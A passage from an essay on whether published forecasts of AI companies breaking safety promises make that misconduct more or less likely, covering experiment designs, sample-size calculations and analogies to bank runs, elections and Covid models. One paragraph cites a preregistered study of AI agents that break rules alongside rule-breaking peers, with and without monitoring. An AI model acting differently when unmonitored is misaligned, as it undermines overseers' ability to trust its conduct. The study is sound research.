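Researchers could test the effect by adding only a forecast to the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran online. Before the first round, each pair of players would read a forecast of how often competitors choose Unsafe. The forecast would be pessimistic for a third of the pairs, optimistic for another third, and close to what players already expect for the rest. The first choice would best isolate the forecast's effect, because players wouldn't yet have seen each other's choices.

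Researchers could vary the forecasts that players read without lying to them. They could ask a few hundred people to forecast the players' behaviour, then randomly assign each pair of players a high, middling or low forecast to read. The players would know they were reading one person's guess.

Economists have tried something similar with bank runs. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) had groups of depositors decide repeatedly whether to withdraw their money or leave it in the bank. Before each decision, everyone saw a random forecast that either many or few people would withdraw. Leaving the money in paid better only if enough other people did the same, and the economists varied how many were enough. That number works like the trust threshold in the game between developers.

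When the threshold was very high, all six groups ended in a run, and when it was very low, none did. The players ignored the forecasts in both cases. With a threshold in between, four of the six groups followed the forecasts throughout. The other two followed them at first and then settled into a permanent run.

A race game could therefore miss the effect if its payoffs were wrong. In the existing game, only the risk of a setback at the end gives players a reason to be cautious. If players in such a game ignored a pessimistic forecast, that wouldn't show that forecasts are harmless in a Stag Hunt. A good test would include several sets of payoffs, at least one of them clearly a Stag Hunt.

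The number of players matters too. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, ran the bank game with more than 1,200 people, some in groups of 10 and others in groups of more than 80. They told players in the instructions that the forecasts "can be right or wrong" and that the experimenter knew no better than the players. Some of the small groups followed the forecasts, though not dependably, and none of the large groups did. In the version where waiting stopped paying once 30% of depositors withdrew, the large groups quickly ended in a run whatever the forecast. There are few leading AI developers, so the small groups resemble them more, but the experiment is still a reason not to assume that nine players will behave as two do.

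Players might cut corners only because they fear that their rival believes the forecast. To test this, researchers could show the forecast to both players in some pairs and privately to one player in others. If that fear is the cause, the forecast should have more effect when both players know that they have both read it.

The forecast must not change the payoffs. This is a difficulty with another experiment, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), in which 201 people repeatedly faced an AI's prediction of whether they would take one box or two. The AI made the same prediction every time, whatever they did. Its accuracy rose significantly when the prediction was two boxes, and stayed roughly the same when it was one. The paper calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But in the standard version of this puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a prediction of two boxes also leaves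 one of them empty, so a player who meets that prediction every time soon has a good reason to take both. A journalist who predicts misconduct has no such control over a developer's payoffs.

### Asking the people who work there

Players recruited online know little about AI companies, so researchers could also study the question in a survey experiment with people who work at those companies. Some would read an article predicting that their company's rivals will skip promised tests, while others would read an equally long article on a neutral topic. All would then decide what to recommend at an imaginary meeting about a release whose promised tests are running late.

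Researchers have already run randomised experiments on AI specialists. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One part used three versions of a scenario about a tech company's project on AI sentience to test whether safeguards and norms affected respondents' support for it. It drew 479 usable answers, or about 160 for each version. With that many people, and answers as varied as theirs, an experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 points on a scale from −2 to 2, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

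Many of those researchers presumably work at universities. Reaching developers' own staff is harder, because the employer may object and an anonymous respondent may not work there. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It checks that respondents really work at these companies by controlling where it recruits them. An experiment could recruit participants the same way.

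People who answer a whistleblowers' survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. They have also read years of predictions, so one more article may have no effect on them even if earlier ones did. And an engineer who makes a recommendation in an imaginary meeting doesn't risk losing a bonus or a manager's goodwill, as they could by delaying a real release.

### Randomising real forecasts

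Forecasters could also experiment with what they publish. In an experiment published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White got 48 mostly small American media outlets to run articles on chosen subjects at randomly selected times. Over the following week, the extra discussion of those subjects on Twitter totaled about 63% of a normal day's volume. The experiment showed that news can change what the public talks about, but nobody has used its method to test whether news changes what an AI company does.

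The effect could be tested on individual promises with deadlines, such as a developer's pledge to publish a safety report by March. A forecaster could estimate the probability that each of 40 promises will be broken, publish a random 20 of the forecasts, and leave the other 20 sealed with a third party until the deadlines have passed. The promises with sealed forecasts would provide an estimate of how often developers break promises when no forecast is published, which ordinary forecasting records lack. If developers broke 12 of the 20 promises with published forecasts and 8 of the 20 with sealed ones, publication would appear to have made broken promises more likely.

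An experiment could publish forecasts about some of the companies' promises and keep forecasts about others sealed. With 20 promises in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 44 percentage points, and a smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The promises would also come from a few companies, so they wouldn't be fully independent. A company that reads a forecast about one promise may become more careful about all of them, which would make the two groups look alike even if the forecasts had a large effect.

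Keeping a warning secret for an experiment is morally troubling if the warning might have prevented something terrible. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by publishing every warning and randomising only the wording. For example, half of the articles might say that a company "will probably" miss its deadline, and the other half that it "could".

### Before and after a famous prediction

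An event study compares a company just before and just after a past prediction appeared. Financial markets suit this method because prices change by the minute. Arifovic and Jiang describe a study by Gade and colleagues (2013) of what politicians said during the euro crisis. Between January 2009 and October 2011, the extra interest that Greece, Ireland and Portugal paid compared with Germany tended to rise when politicians used more negative words and fall when they used more positive ones. Politicians also sound gloomier when things are going badly, so the rise in interest may have caused some of the negative words.

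The failure of IndyMac, an American bank, shows how hard it is to tell from a single event whether a prediction helped cause the outcome. On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter that questioned whether the bank was viable. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and regulators closed the bank. Many people blamed the letter, but Schumer wrote it because IndyMac had already lost a great deal of money on mortgages, and a sound bank might have survived the same letter.

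AI safety has no measure that is updated daily, as a price can be. The Future of Life Institute's index comes out far too rarely for researchers to separate the effect of one prediction from that of everything else that happened between editions. Comparing grades across its six categories could still be useful. If a wave of predictions were followed by better grades for information sharing and public messaging, but not for risk assessment, developers might have improved mainly what they tell people.

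Measures based on disclosure can't settle that question. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies only on information they had released themselves. The paper acknowledges that a company may keep a commitment without publishing evidence of it, and may have security reasons for not describing how it protects its models from theft. A company that answered a critic by publishing more would score higher even if it changed nothing else. Measures based on timing are harder to improve through publicity. Outsiders can see whether a safety report came out on the day of a model's release, and outside testers can often say how many days they had with the model.

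### What decision-makers wrote down

A developer's internal documents can show how a specific prediction affected a decision, which no statistical comparison can do. Ideally, they would include a plan from before the prediction was published, an email in which an executive cites the prediction, and a different plan from the following week.

Lawsuits sometimes produce records like these. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made public an email from May 2015, before the company existed, in which Sam Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email shows an expectation about rivals, but it doesn't mention any published forecast, and it concerns whether to compete in developing AI, not whether to break a promise. The California attorney general's suit against OpenAI might bring out more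 relevant documents.

Decision-makers also comment in public. In a 2023 post, linked in the forum thread of alleged self-fulfilling prophecies, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, got many people interested in AGI and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If that is true, warnings helped create one of the companies that people now warn about. But Altman was looking back more than seven years, and his short post may have been partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense.

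An executive may cite a newspaper because it sounds better than citing the sales forecast, and may leave out an article that did persuade them. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about what they write down. So if the records don't mention a prediction, that is weak evidence that it had no influence, unless investigators have the complete correspondence and can question the people who wrote it.

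### How many people it takes

Suppose that 50% of players choose Unsafe after a neutral forecast, and that a pessimistic one raises this to 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and at most a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

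In the formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 people in each group after rounding up. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A rise from 50% to 55% would require 1,562 people in each group.

This assumes that everyone chooses independently. That is true in the first round, when partners know nothing about each other, but afterwards they react to each other, so each person adds less new information. If ρ is the correlation between partners' choices, the number of people needed must be multiplied by 1 + ρ. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model included a measure of how much pairs differed, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. Each group would then need about 450 people, or 225 pairs. If partners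 always ended up behaving identically, each group would need 770 people.

Three groups of 450 would require 1,350 players. More than a quarter of the recruits to the existing experiment didn't finish it, so researchers should expect to recruit about 1,870. Players in that experiment received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. At the same rates, payments would total less than £10,000 before the platform's fees, an amount a research grant could easily cover.

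A conventional field trial on leading AI developers is impossible, however well funded, because there are too few of them and no proper comparison group. Axios counted nine developers in the July 2026 index. Suppose researchers randomly chose five of them as the subjects of predictions, and four of those five then committed misconduct, compared with one of the other four. The rates would be 80% and 25%, but even if predictions had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 21% of the time. The other four companies would also be affected by the predictions, since their executives would see the same news coverage.

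The leading AI developers have enough employees, at least in principle, for a survey with two groups of 385. Jasmine Wang's guess about the share of staff who signed the July 2026 letter implies that these developers employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, so the survey would need about one in twenty of them. But only a few dozen people decide when a model is released, and surveying other employees can't show how those few would react.

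### Telling the mechanisms apart

To learn why a pessimistic forecast might lead players to choose Unsafe, researchers could ask each player, just before the first move, how likely the rival is to choose Safe, how many companies out of ten would skip the tests, and how likely anyone is to find out. The answers would measure trust in the rival, the descriptive norm and the expected chance of discovery. Paying players for accurate answers would encourage them to think. The questions themselves might make players suspicious, so some players should start the game without answering them.

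Researchers could use the answers to estimate how much of the effect comes from lost trust, a method called mediation analysis. Suppose the pessimistic forecast raises Unsafe choices by 10 percentage points and lowers trust in the rival by 15 points. Suppose also that, among players who read the same forecast, the chance of choosing Unsafe is 0.4 percentage points higher for each point lower their trust is. Multiplying 15 by 0.4 gives 6, so 6 of the 10 points seem to come from lost trust and the other 4 from something else.

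This calculation is valid only if, among similar players who read the same forecast, differences in trust are as good as random. The experiment doesn't guarantee that, because the coin toss decided which forecast each player read but not how much each player trusted the rival. Cynical people may both trust less and cut more corners, whatever their rivals do. If cynicism accounts for half of the 0.4, the share that comes from lost trust is 3 points rather than 6. Another problem is that a player who decides that most companies skip their tests will probably trust this rival less too, so there may be no single correct way to divide the effect between norms and trust.

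Changing the mechanism directly gives better evidence. If some players learn their rival's first move before choosing their own, a forecast can't reduce their uncertainty about that move, so any effect it has on them must have another cause. Researchers could also pair some players with a computer that follows a fixed list of moves, and show them a forecast about other people. An effect in this group would suggest that norms play a role.

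*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) uses a design that would separate the effect of norms from the effect of fearing discovery. Each subject works alongside peers who break the rules, follow them or stay silent, either with or without monitoring, which makes six conditions. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, including pilot data. The subjects are AI agents built on seven language models, so the results may not apply to engineers, but the same experiment could be run with people. If a prediction restrains people only because they think somebody will now check, it should have little effect when they know that nobody can. If it works by making carelessness seem normal, it should still have some effect when they are unmonitored.

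Testing whether monitoring changes the effect of a forecast by 10 points takes about 770 players in each of four groups, four times the total needed to detect a 10-point effect of the forecast alone.

### Deciding in advance what would count

People who already have an opinion about predictions could explain away almost any result, so the researchers should publish their criteria before they begin. For the race game, let the effect be the share of Unsafe first choices after a pessimistic forecast minus the share after a neutral one. An effect smaller than five points in either direction is probably too small to worry about. The criteria could then be:

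| 95% confidence interval for the effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Self-fulfilling |
| Entirely below zero | Self-defeating |
| Includes zero, and lies entirely between −5 and +5 points | No effect large enough to matter |
| Includes zero, and extends beyond −5 or +5 points | Undecided |

Showing that there is no important effect requires the most people. With 385 in each group, the interval extends about seven points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could never reach the third conclusion. Each group would need about 2,100 people to have an 80% chance of reaching it when the true effect is zero. Many published experiments that found "no significant effect" of some message belong in the last row.

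The researchers should apply the criteria separately to each set of payoffs and each level of monitoring, because opposite effects could otherwise cancel out in the average.

The best evidence of a self-fulfilling effect on real developers would be companies breaking promises more often when a forecast is published than when it stays sealed, together with documents in which managers cite a published prediction as their reason for giving up on a test. Fewer broken promises when the forecast is published, together with documents showing that managers ordered tests because a journalist was likely to ask, would suggest a self-defeating effect. Nearly equal rates over hundreds of promises, with no mention of the predictions in complete records from several contested decisions, would suggest no effect. Collecting hundreds of promises with clear deadlines would probably take years, even if forecasters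 pooled their work.

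## Whether forecasters should hold back

Forecasters have to decide now what to publish, but an experiment that settles whether predictions of misconduct do harm is probably years away. Suppose an analyst estimates a 60% chance that a leading developer will skip the tests it has promised to finish by March. She suspects that publishing the estimate will change the probability, but she doesn't know in which direction or by how much. She has at least five options.

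| Option | Honesty | Usefulness | Likely effect on misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the estimate as usual | Honest if she says how sure she is | Everyone gets the warning | Could go either way |
| Publish a conditional forecast ("if no outside audit is required, then...") | Honest if she has evidence that audits matter | Shows regulators what to change | Good if it makes an audit more likely |
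| Publish the estimate and the effect she expects it to have | The most complete | Slight, while nobody knows the effect | Much the same as publishing as usual |
| Tell only those who can act | Nothing false, but the public doesn't know | High, if they do act | Rivals' trust survives, but the company faces less pressure |
| Stay silent | Nothing false, but she conceals a risk | None | None, unless readers interpret the silence |

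### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasters have argued about this problem for years, because people may not bother to vote if they think one side is almost certain to win. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested the idea with a voting game played by 1,171 people. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. In each of five rounds, players could pay $1 to vote, which improved their team's chances. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before players decided, the researchers showed them a randomly chosen projected vote share and probability of winning for their team.

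When the probability was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The researchers found no evidence that it mattered whether the team was ahead or behind, so players seem to have been about as likely to skip voting when they expected to lose as when they expected to win. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

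A separate survey experiment with 4,151 people found that the way a forecast is presented affects what people expect. In an imaginary Senate race, a candidate was projected to get 55% of the vote, which was equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw only the 87% figure expected 64.6%. A reader who learns that misconduct is "87% likely" could similarly conclude that 87% of companies will commit it.

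The game was not an election, and the survey found no such drop in people's intention to vote, which was about 93% whichever forecast they had seen. In field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but telling them by postcard did not. Even if forecasts keep some people at home, the result doesn't change if both candidates lose equal numbers of voters. Westwood and colleagues suspected that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because Democrats saw more of them, but acknowledged in R-bloggers' *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* that their work couldn't show whether forecasts had decided the election.

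The benefits of election forecasts are uncertain too. Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Dean Knox later argued in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to tell how good the forecasts are. Forecasts about a handful of AI developers have the same weakness.

The closest equivalent to a voter here is a regulator, campaigner or engineer deciding whether to try to stop a company from skipping its tests. If they react as the players did, they will try hardest when the forecast is near 50%, and a forecast close to certainty will discourage them.

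### Epidemic models that changed the epidemic

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a model of the Covid-19 epidemic. It projected that under Britain's existing policy, patients would need far more critical-care beds than the country had. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that publishing the model changed the epidemic. The government altered its strategy immediately and adopted almost all of the team's recommendations within days. Its scientific advisers had been offering a choice of measures, but on 18 March they made a single recommendation, to close schools. People may also have met others less because they had seen the projections, but this is harder to establish, since they could have been reacting to the number of cases.

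Critics later called the model too pessimistic because the epidemic hadn't followed its worst scenarios. Van Basshuysen and colleagues replied that those scenarios described what would happen without stricter measures, so avoiding them didn't prove the model wrong. But they thought the controversy might have made ministers more reluctant to order the short lockdown their advisers asked for that autumn.

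They compared the modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. Nobody thinks less of the doctor if he changes them and survives. In their view, a model can likewise deserve credit afterwards for a good effect, but modellers shouldn't design or choose a model to produce one, a practice they called "wishful modelling".

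Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard objected in 2022 that influencing events "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits of the measures against Covid outweighed the drawbacks, so a scientist who picks a worst case to frighten the public makes that judgement for them. In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) replied that a doctor does intend to change her patient's behaviour, and that this is acceptable because she does it openly.

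Neither side would let forecasters alter a number to get the outcome they want. Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, proposed a test that Ortmann quotes: modellers' choices should stay the same if their views about which outcome is desirable change. An analyst who believes the probability is 60% would fail the test by publishing 90% to frighten regulators, or 20% to preserve developers' trust in each other. Ortmann objects that forecasters would have to ignore harm they can foresee to pass the test. The analyst could respect both points by keeping her estimate at 60% and considering the consequences only when she decides what else to say and whom to tell.

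### What a condition adds

Suppose the analyst instead publishes a conditional forecast, with a 70% chance that the company skips its tests if no law requires an outside audit and a 20% chance if one does. Legislators can then prevent the misconduct by requiring an audit, without proving her wrong.

The condition is less reassuring to a rival company, which has to guess what legislators will do. If it sees only a 10% chance of such a law, it will put the overall risk at 65%, nearly as bad as 70%. If the forecast helps raise the chance of a law to 50%, the risk falls to 45%. A conditional forecast therefore does the most good when its readers could realistically affect whether the condition is met.

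Ortmann has a similar worry about bank runs. Unlike a patient, who controls his own habits, a single bank customer can't control how many others withdraw. An economist might correctly say that a run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. But if the warning makes customers so nervous that 5% is enough to start a run, even the conditional forecast becomes wrong.

The analyst could also report how she expects publication to affect the risk. This would at least make clear whether 60% is the risk before or after readers react. But she would usually have to admit that she doesn't know whether publication would raise or lower the risk.

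Even if she did know, she might not be able to choose a forecast by its accuracy. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. Van Basshuysen describes a similar choice in climate policy in *Performative Power in Science*. Ortmann and Walter Veit argued that if a hopeful model and a gloomy one would both be self-fulfilling, scientists should choose the one that leads to cooperation. That is a good reason to publish the 10% forecast for the bank, but nobody knows enough about how AI developers respond to forecasts to apply the same reasoning to them.

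### Telling a few people, or nobody

A private warning could let a regulator ask for test results without damaging rivals' trust in each other. There is little evidence on how well this works with AI developers. The regulator may ignore the warning, and the public won't know there was one. If the warning goes to the company itself, managers who intend to skip the tests have time to prepare an excuse. The analyst can reduce these risks by setting a date on which she will publish anyway, as security researchers often do when they report a software flaw.

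Complete silence about a company can also reveal more than the analyst intends. Suppose readers know that her estimates of the risk of misconduct are equally often 20%, 50% and 80%, and that she publishes only the 20% ones because she fears doing harm. When she says nothing about a company she has studied, they should put the risk at 65%, the average of the two estimates she withholds. They then trust the company less, but a regulator has no evidence to act on.

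### The case for restraint

Forecasters can most easily justify holding back a confident claim that every developer will defect. In a Stag Hunt, a company that believes this claim will stop being careful, however low its trust threshold is. The claim may also discourage people who could prevent the misconduct, as near-certain forecasts discouraged voters in the voting game. Regulators would lose little if the forecaster softened the claim, because it doesn't tell them which company to inspect or what to look for.

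Climate policy is a close parallel. In 2014 the UN's climate panel expressed "high confidence" that climate change is a tragedy of the commons, in which each country gains by continuing to pollute whatever the others do. Ortmann reports that the philosopher Matthew Kopec worried that governments that accepted this description would make it true by deciding that cutting emissions alone was pointless. His worry is plausible, but governments also had strong economic reasons to keep polluting, so it is hard to say how much difference the description made.

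Such sweeping claims usually go beyond the evidence anyway. Anthropic, for example, gave METR the employee-like access it had promised. In these cases, restraint mostly means being accurate and doesn't require the forecaster to hide anything.

The decision is harder for a forecaster with good evidence that nearly all developers will break a promise. Suppose publishing this forecast raises the risk of a breach by 3 percentage points if regulators ignore it and lowers it by 10 points if they act. Publication then reduces the expected risk if the chance that regulators act is above 3/13, or about 23%. So the forecaster has a much better reason to publish while legislators are debating an audit law than when nobody can respond.

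### The case for publishing

Forecasters who hold back deprive people of a warning they may need. A regulator may not know that a company's tests are running late, and an engineer who objects to a release has no published forecast to cite. The public also has an interest in knowing about the risk, whether or not publication reduces it.

If forecasters kept quiet for fear of causing misconduct, companies would also find it easier to blame critics for their own choices. A board that cuts its testing because it has read that rivals will cut theirs has still chosen to break its own promise. It could have asked the rivals for evidence, or finished the tests and accepted a delay. The prediction may have been one cause of the decision, but that doesn't make the forecaster responsible for it. Similarly, if the worry is that AI systems will learn bad behaviour from forecasts, developers can filter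 their training text.

Withholding a forecast for the public's own good also means deciding on the public's behalf. Ortmann considers it manipulation when an economist hides a prediction of a bank run to prevent the run, just as when an economist publishes a prediction for its effect. He thinks such manipulation can be justified, particularly when every available choice would influence the outcome.

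Finally, nobody can enforce silence, and van Basshuysen points out that other people can reproduce a prediction one researcher keeps private. The forecasters most likely to hold back are those who worry about the consequences, so readers would be left with forecasts from those who don't. Van Basshuysen quotes the economist Diane Coyle, who thinks economists already win attention with "confident statements of extreme views".

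Van Basshuysen worries less about predictions that change events than about claims that have more influence than their evidence justifies. His example is a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of GDP to negative economic growth. Politicians used it to justify spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error and flaws in its methods. He recommends more competition between views. For predictions of misconduct, this would mean publishing better-supported forecasts to compete with exaggerated ones.

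### Three ways to word a warning

If forecasters should generally speak up, they still have to choose their words. The table compares three statements a journalist might make about the same industry. The effects it lists are inferences from the games, bribery messages and corporate ratings described earlier. Nobody has tested these statements on AI developers.

| Wording | Trust between rivals | What seems normal | Reward for being careful | Chance of discovery |
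|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Companies will always cut corners" | Falls for all companies | Cutting corners | Falls, because readers doubt any good conduct | Barely changes |
| "Three of five companies missed this commitment last year" | Falls for the three and rises for the other two, if named | Missing the commitment | Rises for the two, if named | Rises, because people know what to check |
| "Companies without outside audits are more likely to miss it" | Falls for unaudited companies and rises for audited ones | Depends on how many have audits | Rises for companies that accept an audit | Rises if regulators or customers demand audits |

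Predicting that companies will always cut corners can encourage misconduct in more ways than other predictions can, and help prevent it in fewer. It might still prompt a legislator to propose a law, but it doesn't indicate what the law should require.

The statement that three companies in five missed the commitment describes past misconduct, although many readers will treat it as a prediction. It is easy to check and gives journalists an obvious question to ask this year. Its main danger is that it makes missing the commitment sound normal, as the old signs in the Petrified Forest may have done for theft. Naming the two companies that kept the commitment would reduce that danger and give them some credit. The statement could also help a rival with a safety framework like OpenAI's to justify weaker safeguards, because it documents what another developer has done.

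The statement about audits gives regulators something to require and companies a way to prove the forecaster wrong. But it needs more evidence than the other two. Suppose the two companies that kept the commitment were also the only two with outside audits. Even if audits made no difference, this match would occur by chance one time in ten. Careful companies may also be more willing to accept audits, so forcing audits on careless ones might achieve less than the comparison suggests.

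A journalist could combine the record with a forecast: "Three of the five companies missed this commitment last year. None of the three had an outside audit, and we think at least one will probably miss it again unless that changes." Readers would still get the warning, and a careful developer would have no reason to conclude that all of its rivals will cheat.
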